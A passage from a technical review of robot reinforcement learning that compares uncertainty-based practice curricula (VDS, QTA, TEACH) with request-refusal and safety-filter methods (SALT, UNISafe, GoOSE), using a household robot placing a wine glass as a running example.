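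Caution during training can also make the robot worse at unfamiliar goals. Yang and colleagues trained agents with a method that subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their average prediction. Raising the multiple from 5 to 7 increased success on familiar goals from 68.5% to 69.9% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 43.1% to 39.4%.

Critics don't reliably disagree in places without data, either. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) studies value functions that include a fixed random component, meant to keep their predictions apart until data pull them together. It reports that this component alone doesn't ensure reliable uncertainty, because under standard training the network has to learn the value and compensate for the random component at the same time. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a modified training method lowered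 the uncertainty where data were dense and kept it high where they were sparse. The value predictions were still poor in parts of the sparse region, so a refusal rule could use the high uncertainty there, but not the predicted value.

A curriculum has the opposite problem, because if disagreement keeps rising with distance from the data, the highest scores go to goals that are much too hard. The method in *Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026), which shapes objects such as ropes and cables, avoids this by first restricting the candidates to goals of intermediate difficulty. It then favours those that are far apart from each other and on which its predictions are uncertain.

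### Query The Agent and the quality of the estimates

*Query The Agent* (Alverio, Katz and Barbu, 2022) makes the strongest criticism of VDS as a curriculum, which is that it measures the uncertainty of the wrong networks. The critics in the VDS ensemble are separate from the agent's own value function, and the two can drift apart during training. The critics might then agree on a goal's value while the agent is still uncertain about that goal.

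This objection is reasonable but not decisive. The separate critics evaluate the agent's current policy, because their training targets use the actions that policy would choose. But they don't share the errors of the value function that trains the policy. Refusal depends on whether the policy will succeed, and separate critics might even be useful as an independent check.

Alverio and colleagues also point out that VDS needs privileged access to the whole goal space, including places the agent has never seen. This access is easy to provide in a maze with known coordinates but harder for a robot whose goals are camera images.

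Query The Agent (QTA) chooses goals only from states the agent has already visited. The agent has three critics that train together, each with an extra layer that predicts the next state from the critic's internal features. QTA measures uncertainty by how much the three predictions differ. The reasoning is that features good enough to predict values should also be good enough to predict what happens next.

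The researchers tested QTA in two families of long two-dimensional mazes, with 12 runs per maze. Hindsight relabelling with uniform goals never reached the goal in the time allowed. VDS was competitive in the shorter mazes but fell behind in the longer ones and failed to solve many of them. QTA needed fewer steps than MEGA, the density-based method from the previous section, although MEGA came close in the longest mazes. QTA performed much worse when the researchers replaced its uncertainty measure with disagreement between the critics' values.

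They explain this by counting sources of error. A value estimate combines errors in the reward, the next state and the estimate of everything that follows, while a next-state prediction has only one of these. But the extra errors come from estimating value, which the agent needs to do when deciding whether to refuse a goal. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) distinguishes myopic uncertainty from uncertainty about value, and QTA's measure seems to be myopic. The household robot may predict its gripper's next position exactly without being able to predict whether the glass will end up on the shelf.

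One property of QTA that would help with refusal is that its uncertainty measure can detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses skills it had already learned. In the QTA experiments, uncertainty generally fell during training but rose again during episodes of forgetting, so the agent returned to places where it had lost skills. A count of past visits would not have detected the forgetting.

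A more recent test also favours an alternative to VDS. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *TEACH*, agree that value estimates are noisy, but they drop the ensemble altogether. Their method tracks the average value that the agent's own critic predicts for each goal and calculates how much this prediction has varied over recent steps:

δ_C(g, t) = (1/n) Σ (C_k(g) − C̄(g))²,

where C_k(g) is the prediction at step k, C̄(g) is its average over the last n steps, and n is usually 10. The agent practises most on goals whose predictions are moving. For example, a prediction that has climbed from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a high score, while one that has stayed at 0.5 gets none.

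Chaudhary and Behera compared TEACH with VDS, uniform sampling and two other curricula on 11 simulated tasks, most from families that Zhang and colleagues used. They ran the official VDS code and repeated each experiment with seven random seeds. They report that TEACH consistently outperformed all four, and that the length of the window made little difference. The result suggests that a good curriculum doesn't need an ensemble, at least in simulation.

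However, the TEACH score would be no better than disagreement as a basis for refusal, and it might be worse. It is near zero both for a goal that the robot has mastered and for one on which it has stopped improving. The score is also the same whether the prediction rises or falls by a given amount, so it doesn't show whether the robot is learning to place the glass or forgetting how.

### Ranking goals and setting a cut-off

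Zhang and colleagues found that rough estimates of uncertainty were good enough, but Alverio and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they added random noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 to QTA's estimates, performance suffered and eventually collapsed. They take this as evidence that QTA depends on very precise estimates.

The way QTA converts scores into probabilities probably explains much of the conflict. It rescales the uncertainties to run from 0 to 1 and picks a goal with uncertainty ε with a probability proportional to

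max(626ε − 591, 0).

This is zero unless ε is above 0.944, so the agent practises only on goals in the top 6% of the scale. If the noise was on the same scale, its standard deviation of 0.05 was almost as wide as that band and would have thoroughly reshuffled the goals inside it. VDS with f(δ) = δ gives every candidate some chance of being chosen and is less sensitive to errors in the ranking. The steep formula may also partly explain why value disagreement did poorly inside QTA.

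A curriculum needs only a roughly correct ranking of goals, and how accurate it must be depends on how strongly the curriculum favours the top-ranked goals. Mistakes also do little harm, since overrating a goal that the robot has already mastered wastes little more than an attempt.

A refusal threshold requires the size of each deviation to be meaningful, as well as the ranking of the goals. If the critics' values in the three-goal example were closer together, so that every deviation was a third as large, the practice shares would stay the same. But the glass would have a deviation of 0.082 and the rule would accept it, even though the robot would be no better at placing glasses.

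Changes of scale like this are common. Yang and colleagues found that the range of disagreement varied between environments, so GOAT rescales it using the largest and smallest values in its recent training data. They still had to tune the strength of the weighting for each group of tasks, and they call for a more stable method. Rescaling works for weighting training examples, but it makes a fixed threshold hard to interpret. As the robot learns and its largest disagreements shrink, a rescaled score of 0.5 corresponds to an ever smaller disagreement.

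To calibrate the score against actual outcomes, engineers would have the robot attempt a sample of goals, record which attempts fail and choose a threshold that keeps failures among the accepted goals below some limit. This may be impossible when the score is disagreement alone. In the three-goal example, the mug and the impossible bottle have the same deviation, so every threshold accepts both or refuses both. Engineers could calibrate the pessimistic estimate instead, since it puts the mug and the bottle at opposite ends of the scale.

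*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) gives an example of the evidence a threshold needs, though for a different score. The agents move through small grids one square at a time. For each goal, Dash calculates the fraction of neighbouring squares from which the policy's next step leads onto the goal. If the fraction is zero, the agent can never enter the goal from outside. Dash tests a fixed rule that predicts a low success rate whenever the fraction is 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals the rule flagged had low success rates, and the rule flagged 92.9% of all goals with low success rates. It performed similarly on larger grids, on grids with a bottleneck and under other training methods.

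These worlds are far simpler than a kitchen. Nothing in them is random, and Dash could run the policy from every starting square. The agent still failed to reach some goals that passed the test, because the policy led it into a loop elsewhere in the grid. But the study compares a fixed cut-off with measured failures, which the VDS and QTA experiments don't do.

Dash trained 20 agents with the same method in the same grid, changing only the random seed, and their average success rates ranged from 26% to 67%. Engineers would therefore have to calibrate each robot separately and repeat the calibration as it continues to learn.

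### Random outcomes

*DarkAlley* (Garland and Walter, 2026) argues that randomness in a goal's outcome can keep the critics disagreeing even after many visits, although in principle they should eventually agree. The agent would then keep returning to places where it has nothing to learn, which would be the goal-conditioned version of the noisy television problem. *DarkAlley* is a thesis proposal and reports no results. It says that nobody has studied this problem for goal-conditioned agents. Garland and Walter plan to start by measuring how existing methods degrade when standard environments become random.

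Both views may be right. If the wooden ball stays on its shelf half the time and each critic learns from its own n attempts, the standard deviation of their estimates is about √(0.25/n), which is 0.1 after 25 attempts and 0.05 after 100. The disagreement does disappear, but slowly, and in the meantime VDS would keep sending the robot back to the ball. If the outcome were certain, the critics would agree after one attempt each.

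Real critics are usually trained on the same data, so they can all make the same error. If the ball stays put in all of the first four attempts, which has a one in sixteen chance, every critic is trained on four successes and no failures. Their predictions may then be similar but much too high, with low disagreement because the critics learned from the same lucky attempts.

Other measures of uncertainty mix noise with novelty more directly. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that use the total spread of their predictions, which includes the randomness they expect in the outcome. In the paper's example, one region is much noisier than the rest. The total spread is highest there, although the model has plenty of data about that region. Expected information gain, which measures how much a new observation would teach the model, stays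 low there.

When the noise is equal everywhere, differences in total spread still mostly reflect gaps in the agent's knowledge. Total spread is therefore good enough for a curriculum but not for a refusal threshold. Suppose equal noise adds 0.1 to each score in the three-goal example. The glass still ranks first and gets 61% of the practice. But the mug and the bottle score 0.108, so with a threshold of 0.1 the robot refuses all three goals, including the mug, which it almost never drops.

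Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a curriculum away from noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* monitors learning progress, and Garland and Walter want to estimate how learnable a goal is, meaning whether another visit would reduce the agent's uncertainty. Either approach should eventually remove the wooden ball from practice, since more attempts would teach the robot nothing. The refusal rule still has to account for the ball, because someone who asks for it on that shelf will find it on the floor half the time. The robot therefore needs to keep an estimate of its success rate long after the curriculum has dropped the goal.

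## Refusing requested goals with SALT and a calibrated safety filter

SALT (Safe ALTernatives), which Jeong and Bajcsy built to screen users' requests, directly estimates whether the robot will fail at a request, for example by breaking a wine glass it was asked to put on a high shelf. Rarity and disagreement don't measure this. If failure looks too likely, the robot offers a similar goal that it expects to achieve. The estimate covers only the kinds of failure that the designers listed in advance. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) try to cover the rest by treating the robot's own uncertainty as a hazard. Their filter therefore needs a refusal threshold, and a curriculum can make that threshold miscalibrated even if the robot's behaviour never changes.

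### Reaching the goal without a failure

SALT takes a finished policy and asks how it would fare on each goal. The designers supply two functions. The first, l_g(s), measures how far the robot is from completing goal g, and is zero or less once it has done so. The second, h_g(s), measures how close the robot is to a failure, and is above zero when one occurs. The value of a goal combines them:

V(s; g) = min over τ of max{ l_g(s_τ), max over κ ≤ τ of h_g(s_κ) }

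where s_τ is the state after the policy has run for τ steps from s. The value is zero or less only if the robot completes the goal at some step and no failure has occurred up to then.

Suppose the household robot takes three steps to put the glass on the shelf, and l_g falls from 0.30 to 0.10 to −0.02. If h_g is −0.20, −0.05 and −0.10 at those steps, the value is −0.02 and the robot accepts the request. If the glass hits the edge of the shelf at the second step, so that h_g rises to 0.04 there, the value is 0.04 and the robot refuses, even though the glass would still end up on the shelf. With a value function that adds up rewards, a quick arrival could outweigh the collision.

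A network can learn this value one step at a time, because it satisfies the reach-avoid Bellman equation:

V(s; g) = max{ h_g(s), min{ l_g(s), V(s′; g) } }

where s′ is the next state. In the example with the collision, the value at the last step is −0.02. One step earlier it is max{0.04, min{0.10, −0.02}} = 0.04, and at the start it is max{−0.20, min{0.30, 0.04}} = 0.04. The failure carries back to the moment when the robot has to answer the request. In training, Jeong and Bajcsy add a discount factor that rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, which lets them use standard reinforcement learning methods. The exact discounted value is never below the true one, so it errs towards refusal, but the network's approximation of it can err in either direction.

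One network can cover every goal by treating the goal as an extra part of the state that stays fixed during an attempt. In the navigation experiment, the first three coordinates give a simulated vehicle's position and heading, and the fourth gives the point at the end of a corridor where the user wants it to go. The driving policy learned by imitating 50 expert runs to each of three such points. The value network trained on goals all along the corridor's end, so it could also judge requests that the expert runs didn't cover.

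SALT trains its value network on simulated runs of the policy, including crashes. It can assess goals that are unfamiliar to the policy because those runs include failures at many of them. This works well as long as the policy stays the same. If the robot keeps practising after deployment, SALT with the old network will still refuse the wine-glass goal after the robot has learned to place the glass, and might accept a goal that the robot can no longer reach. Retraining the network requires a simulator that includes whatever the robot has encountered in the kitchen.

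### Offering another goal

When V(s; g) is above zero, SALT looks for a goal whose value is zero or less and that is as similar as possible to the request. With a handful of objects, it checks each one. With a continuous range of positions, it samples 100 goals around the request, discards those that fail the check and suggests the nearest one left. If none is left, it doubles the variance of the samples and tries again. The person can accept the suggestion or ask for something else.

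How similar two goals are depends on why the person asked. The March 2025 revision of the paper, which added Rosy Chen as an author alongside Jeong and Bajcsy, tests several measures of similarity on ten kitchen objects and three purposes: sorting by colour, microwaving soup and serving wine at a formal dinner. A measure trained on a simulated user's judgements picked the right match in 12 of 15 cases. A language model and a simple comparison of text descriptions each picked the right match in 9. Both selected a white mug in place of a red one when the purpose was sorting by colour.

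The revised paper also reports a study with 20 people from university labs. They saw a table with a red mug, a red bowl and a brown bowl, and said which objects they would accept as substitutes when drinking soup or sorting by colour. The researchers then ran SALT from 1,000 random starting positions for each object. With the trained measure or the language model, the result agreed with people's choices 70% to 100% of the time. This range is generous, because it counts as agreement every case in which SALT judged the original request safe. When SALT had to replace the red bowl, the text comparison agreed with people only 2% of the time for soup and 10% for sorting. For soup, 35% of the participants wanted neither substitute for the red mug, so a plain refusal would have suited them better than a substitute.

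The study measured whether people would accept a suggestion, not whether the robot could then carry it out. A search like this tends to find goals that the value network has misjudged. If the policy fails at every goal near the request, those are the only candidates that can pass the check. In the navigation tests, SALT accepted about 10% of the runs that went on to fail. At that rate, it would accept about ten of every hundred candidates at which the policy would fail. But a network's errors usually cluster, so the real number might be zero or much higher than ten.

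Substitution also affects what the robot learns if it trains on the requests it carries out. When it brings the brown bowl instead of the red one, it gains experience with the brown bowl and none with the red. It needs separate practice to learn the goals it replaces, and it would be sensible to choose the first practice goals from the record of replaced requests.

### SALT against an ensemble

Jeong and Bajcsy compared SALT with an ensemble of five policies trained on the same kind of demonstrations. The ensemble stops the robot when the variance of the policies' proposed actions exceeds a threshold. It measures disagreement about what to do next, whereas VDS measures disagreement among critics about how well an attempt will go. The third monitor in the comparison used an ordinary value function that adds up rewards. The paper reports each result as a share of all runs. In navigation, the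 ensemble flagged failures in 1.92% of runs, missed them in 19.80% and raised a false alarm in 12.31%. The table below converts these shares into separate rates for failing and successful runs.

| Task | Monitor | Runs that failed | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Action ensemble | 21.7% | 8.8% | 15.7% |
| Navigation | Summed reward | 41.7% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
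| Navigation | SALT | 41.7% | 89.5% | 2.2% |
| Manipulation | Action ensemble | 32.7% | 83.9% | 48.5% |
| Manipulation | Summed reward | 26.7% | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Manipulation | SALT | 25.6% | 51.8% | 17.8% |

In navigation, SALT was far better than either alternative. The ensemble flagged successful runs more often than failing ones, so its alarms were slightly worse than random. The five policies may have learned the same wrong turn from similar demonstrations and therefore agreed even when heading into a wall.

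The result for manipulation, where a simulated arm had to lift one of the three objects, is much less clear. The ensemble correctly flagged failures in 27.45% of all runs, compared with SALT's 13.23%, but it also raised false alarms in 32.65%, compared with 13.23%. About one in six of the requests that SALT accepted still failed, compared with about one in eight for the ensemble, but the ensemble stopped the robot in 60% of all runs. SALT was right in 74.4% of its manipulation runs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored the same, because 74.4% of those runs succeeded. SALT is still useful if a dropped glass is worse than an unnecessary refusal, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this.

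The failure rates in the third column make the comparison harder to interpret. If all three monitors had been run on the same policy from similar starting points, these rates should be nearly equal, but in navigation the ensemble's rate is about half the others'. The paper gives no reason for the difference. Converting the results to rates removes the effect of having fewer failures, but the failures may also have been easier or harder to detect. Each monitor was tested at only one threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the ensemble's false alarms in manipulation, but also the number of failures it detected.

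A fairer test would set every monitor to the same rate of accepted failures and then count refusals. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares the refusals of three safety filter designs at the same statistical bound on accepted failures.

The manipulation experiment also defined failure narrowly, as the gripper closing without the object in it, and involved nothing that could spill or shatter. If the household robot's designers forget to include breakage in h_g, SALT will accept a request to put the glass down hard, provided the glass ends up in the right place.

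### Uncertainty as a stand-in for unseen hazards

Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe, a filter that addresses hazards nobody listed or recorded. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a latent state (a list of numbers describing the scene) and predicts how that state will change after each action. A classifier trained on labelled failures recognises known hazards in the latent state.

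The model becomes unreliable in situations that its training data didn't cover. In one example, a simulated car drives into a region it never enters in the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot on the other side. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar would miss this error. UNISafe therefore measures uncertainty about the transition, meaning the combination of the current state and the action.

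To do this, it trains five or ten separate networks to predict the next latent state. Each one gives an average prediction and the amount of scatter it expects around it. The uncertainty score is

u = H(average of the K predicted distributions) − average of the K separate values of H

where H is a version of entropy that is quick to calculate for these distributions. Suppose two networks disagree by 4 cm about where the wine glass will stop. If each expects a scatter of 1 cm, the score is 0.68. If each expects 3 cm, the score is 0.20, because randomness that both networks already expect could account for much of the disagreement. The variance of the two average predictions would be the same in both cases.

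UNISafe counts a transition as a failure if the classifier recognises a known hazard or if u exceeds a threshold ε. It then works backwards from these failures, much as SALT does, to find the states from which the robot can no longer avoid one. While the robot is working, the filter checks each action the policy proposes, and if the next state would be too close to a failure, a fallback policy chooses the action instead. The fallback was learned inside the same world model, so the robot can't fully rely on it in unfamiliar situations. If the fallback's action has an uncertainty above ε, the robot halts and should ask a person for help.

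This is a good answer to the objection that a success predictor can't predict hazards it has never seen. The robot doesn't need an example of a shattered glass to avoid a movement whose result it can't predict. But the method relies on dangerous things being unfamiliar and on the networks disagreeing about them. *When World Models Lie* (2026) argues that uncertainty signals of this kind may not reveal the prediction errors that make a robot unsafe. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can be wrong about familiar situations.

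The researchers encountered the reverse problem in their own experiments. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of a square, and leaving the square was safe but unfamiliar. They switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square because it would have punished the car for driving away. They could do this because they knew the car's true position and that the area outside was harmless. A robot in someone's home would need a person to supply that information.

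### What the filter prevented

In the obstacle experiment, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs and 50 random ones, only a few of which hit the obstacle. Without the uncertainty score, the filter judged 30% of the unsafe states to be safe, compared with 5% when the score was included. Adding the score also raised the share of runs that stayed safe from 63% to 82% in a test using 181 difficult starting positions with the car facing the obstacle.

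The benefit of the uncertainty score depended on how many failures the data contained. With no random runs, the filter without the score was no better than chance at separating safe from unsafe states, while UNISafe reached a balanced accuracy of 84%. With 500 random runs, both versions reached 97%. This suggests that a robot that keeps learning could, through practice, gradually replace the crude warning from uncertainty with direct knowledge of what goes wrong. In a kitchen, though, the robot would have to fail with real glasses to collect that data.

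In a second simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The researchers started each method from 1,000 random positions.

| | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter without the uncertainty score | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

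The last version doesn't separate missing knowledge from expected randomness. It had slightly fewer failures than standard UNISafe but intervened in half of all steps and often prevented the arm from finishing. In the three-goal example, using total spread likewise made the robot refuse even the mug.

UNISafe had a similar effect with a different task policy. Failures fell from 44% to 15%, but success rose only from 52% to 57%. Most of the prevented failures became timeouts, which rose from 4% to 28%, because the filter checks individual actions rather than the whole goal. If placing the glass requires an unfamiliar movement, the robot may accept the request, then keep trying the movement and being overridden until time runs out. Engineers could instead add the uncertainty score to SALT's failure function h_g, so that the robot would decline or replace the goal before starting.

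Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower without knocking it down. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs in which the robot moved without touching the tower. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had all toppled the tower. With UNISafe, the tower fell in 8% of the replays, compared with 82% for the filter without the uncertainty score. UNISafe carried on when the researchers changed the colour of the target block and halted when the scene looked very different from its training data. The results are impressive, although the tower's layout barely varied.

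*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) has since adopted the same uncertainty term to stop a safety policy from exploiting errors in the world model, which can otherwise make dangerous actions look safe. Seo and colleagues also propose using the uncertainty as an exploration reward to improve the model, which would lead the robot to seek out the same transitions that its filter treats as failures.

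### Calibrating the threshold

UNISafe's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold ε. In another experiment with the car, it recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, and lowering ε by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it recognised to 85%.

Seo and colleagues chose ε with conformal prediction. For the block task, they set aside 100 runs from the same source as the training data. For each run, they found the uncertainty that only 5% of its transitions exceeded. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as ε.

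If a new run comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The value exceeds ε only if it takes one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5/101, just under 5%. So in at least 95% of new runs, no more than 5% of the transitions will trigger an alarm. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new runs carries no information about their scores.

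The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs the researchers might have collected. For Jenga, they used only 30 runs and a target of 10%, so the actual false alarm rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. For the car, they used 500 runs and a target of 5%, and the standard deviation is about one point.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions. It doesn't cover how many dangerous transitions the filter will catch, because the calibration runs contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar. Other methods limit accepted failures instead, which requires labelled failures. Both approaches need calibration data that resembles what the robot will encounter. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) state this condition explicitly for a similar detector in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*,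 where the calibration scores must be numerous and representative of those from training.

Prashant and colleagues also treat randomness differently. Their detector deliberately flags transitions with unpredictable outcomes, even if the agent has seen them many times. It could therefore flag the shelf that the wooden ball rolls off half the time, whereas UNISafe's score there would fall towards zero as the networks learned to predict both outcomes.

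### How a curriculum upsets the calibration

An invented example shows what happens when practice changes the mix of goals. Suppose the engineers calibrate the household robot's filter on ordinary use, where 90% of goals are familiar and 10% are frontier goals. The filter flags 1% of the familiar goals and 41% of the frontier goals, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, as intended.

The robot then starts a curriculum in which half of the goals are frontier goals. The overall flagging rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 41% = 21%. The policy, scores and threshold are unchanged, and the filter still flags 41% of frontier goals and 1% of the others. The 5% guarantee applied to the overall rate for the original mix of goals, not to the rate for frontier goals alone.

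The consequences would be worse if the engineers had bounded accepted failures instead. Suppose the filter accepts 1% of failures on familiar goals and 41% of those on frontier goals, and that the failures are mixed in the same proportions. The same change would raise the share of failures that the filter accepts from 5% to 21%.

The effect is stronger when the curriculum uses the same score as the filter. Suppose 5% of candidate goals score above the filter's threshold, and the robot draws 20 candidates at random and practises the one with the highest score. That goal has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of exceeding the threshold. VDS also favours high-scoring goals, but less strongly, because it sometimes picks candidates with lower scores.

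Training also changes the scores, so the engineers have to recalibrate after each update, as with Römer and colleagues' alarm. If any calibration runs have entered the training data, the networks' uncertainty will be unusually low on those runs, and the threshold will be too low for everything else.

### What recalibration restores

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold during use, without assuming that new goals resemble old ones. In a simple version, the robot updates ε after every attempt:

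ε ← ε + η(e − α)

where α is the target rate of false alarms, e is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.095 and an attempt without one lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when there is one false alarm in every 20 attempts.

Adding up the changes over T attempts gives

average false-alarm rate − α = (final ε − initial ε) / (ηT).

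If the scores have a fixed range, ε can't drift far outside it, so the right side shrinks towards zero as T grows. The long-run rate approaches 5% whatever order the goals come in.

This restores the average rate of false alarms, but it doesn't necessarily make the robot safer. Suppose the robot practises every night on an even mix of familiar and frontier goals, and the engineers treat every alarm as false because they want practice to continue. The threshold rises until only 5% of the goals trigger an alarm. Familiar goals then cause almost none, so the rate for frontier goals must have fallen from 41% to about 10%. If someone asks for the wine glass the next morning, the robot is much less likely to refuse, although it may not be any better at placing it. Separate thresholds for practice and requests would prevent this.

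The rule also depends on knowing which alarms were false, but a robot that refuses a goal never finds out whether it would have succeeded. Adaptive filters can avoid this problem by using errors in predicting what happens next, which the robot can observe after every action. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses these errors to adjust when a safe controller takes over. *When World Models Lie* compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next camera image, uses the errors to estimate how wrong the model might be, and judges safety by the worst case within that range. A night of surprising results would therefore tend to make this filter more cautious, whereas the rule based on false alarms would make the robot more permissive. But the observed errors come only from actions the robot has taken, so they are weak evidence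 about a goal it has always refused.

For the wine glass, the most useful guarantee would be a limit on the share of failures the filter accepts, calibrated on the current policy's attempts at similar goals. Frontier practice in simulation or with unbreakable objects can supply the failures needed for calibration. A 5% limit needs at least 19, because with fewer, even a threshold that rejects every recorded failure doesn't guarantee the limit. If the robot fails one attempt in four, collecting 19 failures takes about 76 attempts. If it improves and fails only one in ten, it needs about 190, and none of these attempts can be used for training. Vats and colleagues' robot learned to work a toaster in 30 episodes, so calibrating the filter for an improved skill could take several times as much practice as learning the skill.

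## Postponing a goal until it is shown safe in GoOSE and Leave No Trace

Calibrating a filter for the wine glass takes at least 19 failed placements, which is a lot even with unbreakable glasses. Two earlier designs reduce the need for failures by treating some refusals as temporary. The robot declines a goal, practises something it already has reason to trust, and then reconsiders. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes GoOSE, which measures how safe it is to act near the goal. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the robot learns to undo what it does and blocks any action it probably couldn't undo. Practice changes what the robot refuses in both designs, as it does with Skew-Fit's density. But a refusal ends only when the robot has evidence about the hazard or about its ability to recover, which frequent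 visits alone don't provide.

### Growing a safe set from a known start

GoOSE builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems where the score of every trial must stay above a limit h. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt and applied it, among other problems, to choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where an untested pattern might be painful. SafeOpt predicts the score of each option with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a margin of error, which is smaller near options already tried. Each option x therefore has an interval from l(x) to u(x) that contains its true score with high probability.

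SafeOpt starts from at least one option known to be safe. It also assumes that similar options have similar scores, so that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. An option x′ joins the safe set if some option x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two. In other words, x′ must be safe even if the score at x is as low as the data allow and then falls as fast as possible on the way to x′.

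SafeOpt only tries options in the safe set. A safe option x is called an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the set, which means that a good enough result at x would certify x′ as safe and enlarge the set. SafeOpt tries the option with the widest interval among the expanders and the options that might have the highest score. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapts the method to tune flying robots without knowing L, notes that the most uncertain options usually lie on the boundary of the safe set.

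SafeOpt therefore uses the same interval for practice and for refusal. The width determines what to try next, and the lower end determines what is off limits. With a single score u(g), the refusal rule removed the goals that the curriculum ranked highest. In SafeOpt, a very uncertain option outside the safe set is still off limits, but the robot practises on options whose results could certify it as safe.

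SafeOpt has the drawback of expanding in every direction. If someone asked the household robot to put a glass slightly further along one shelf, it would also explore the limits of all the other shelves. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this expansion "undirected" and describes GoOSE as a response to it.

### Certified, ruled out or not yet

GoOSE is an add-on to an algorithm called the oracle, which proposes goals without knowing whether they are safe. These goals could come from a user's request or, in principle, from a curriculum such as value disagreement sampling, although Turchetta and colleagues didn't test such a curriculum. Safety depends on a separate measurable quantity q, and a goal x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0.

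GoOSE keeps two sets of goals. The pessimistic set contains goals that are safe even in the worst case, by the same rule as SafeOpt's safe set. The optimistic set contains goals that could still turn out to be safe. A goal x belongs to it if some goal z already in it satisfies

u(z) − L · d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0.

The allowance ε is there because measurements are noisy, so the robot can learn q only to a limited accuracy. GoOSE applies both rules repeatedly, so a goal that has just joined a set can bring in its neighbours. A proposed goal then has one of three outcomes:

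- If the goal is in the pessimistic set, the robot tries it.
- If it is only in the optimistic set, the verdict is "not yet". The robot tries a certified goal that could help to certify the proposed one, measures q there, and updates both sets.
- If it is in neither set, GoOSE rules it out and the oracle proposes another.

To choose where to measure, GoOSE ranks the uncertified goals by how useful they would be for reaching the proposed goal, for example by the length of the path between them. It finds the highest-ranked goals that have expanders and measures at the most uncertain of those expanders. If every goal has the same rank, GoOSE explores in all directions again.

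### A glass on a sagging shelf

Suppose the household robot's high shelf has sagged and slopes more steeply towards its right end. A wine glass slides off if the tilt exceeds 3 degrees, so q(x) is 3 minus the tilt at x centimetres from the left end. The family has always kept glasses at the left end, so that end is known to be safe. The engineers assume that the tilt changes by at most 0.1 degrees per centimetre, so L = 0.1, and they set ε = 0.2. The robot can measure the tilt only where it puts a glass down.

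Measurements at the left end show a margin between 1.4 and 1.8 degrees. In the worst case, the margin at 10 cm is 1.4 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.4, so GoOSE certifies that spot. Someone then asks for the glass at 20 cm, where the worst case is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, so the robot can't place it there yet. It first puts the glass down at 10 cm, where its interval is still wide, and measures the tilt. The table shows what different intervals at 10 cm would mean for the request.

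| Interval at 10 cm | Worst case at 20 cm | Best case at 20 cm, less ε | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 2.1 (before measuring) | −0.7 | 0.9 | Not yet |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Certified |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Ruled out |

In the last two rows, the worst case equals the best case minus ε because the interval is exactly ε wide. Once the interval is that narrow, a goal that passes the optimistic test from that spot must also pass the pessimistic one, so the robot can't postpone it forever. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and the interval extends three standard deviations either way, the robot needs about nine measurements at 10 cm. Turchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the total number of measurements, which grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the limit.

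A goal that GoOSE rules out isn't necessarily dangerous. In the last row, the true margin at 20 cm could be anything from −0.5 to 1.7, and most of that range is safe. The robot can't tell whether the spot is safe by measuring only where it is allowed to. A person with a spirit level could check the spot in a minute and, if it is safe, add it to the known-safe set.

### The assumptions and the way back

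The guarantee depends on L. If the tilt could change by 0.2 degrees per centimetre, a margin of 1.1 at 10 cm would be consistent with −0.9 at 20 cm, and the robot would certify a spot from which the glass might slide. Setting L much too high is safe but prevents the robot from learning, because even a good result certifies almost nothing nearby. The smoothness assumption also fails at the end of the shelf, where moving one centimetre further puts the glass on the floor.

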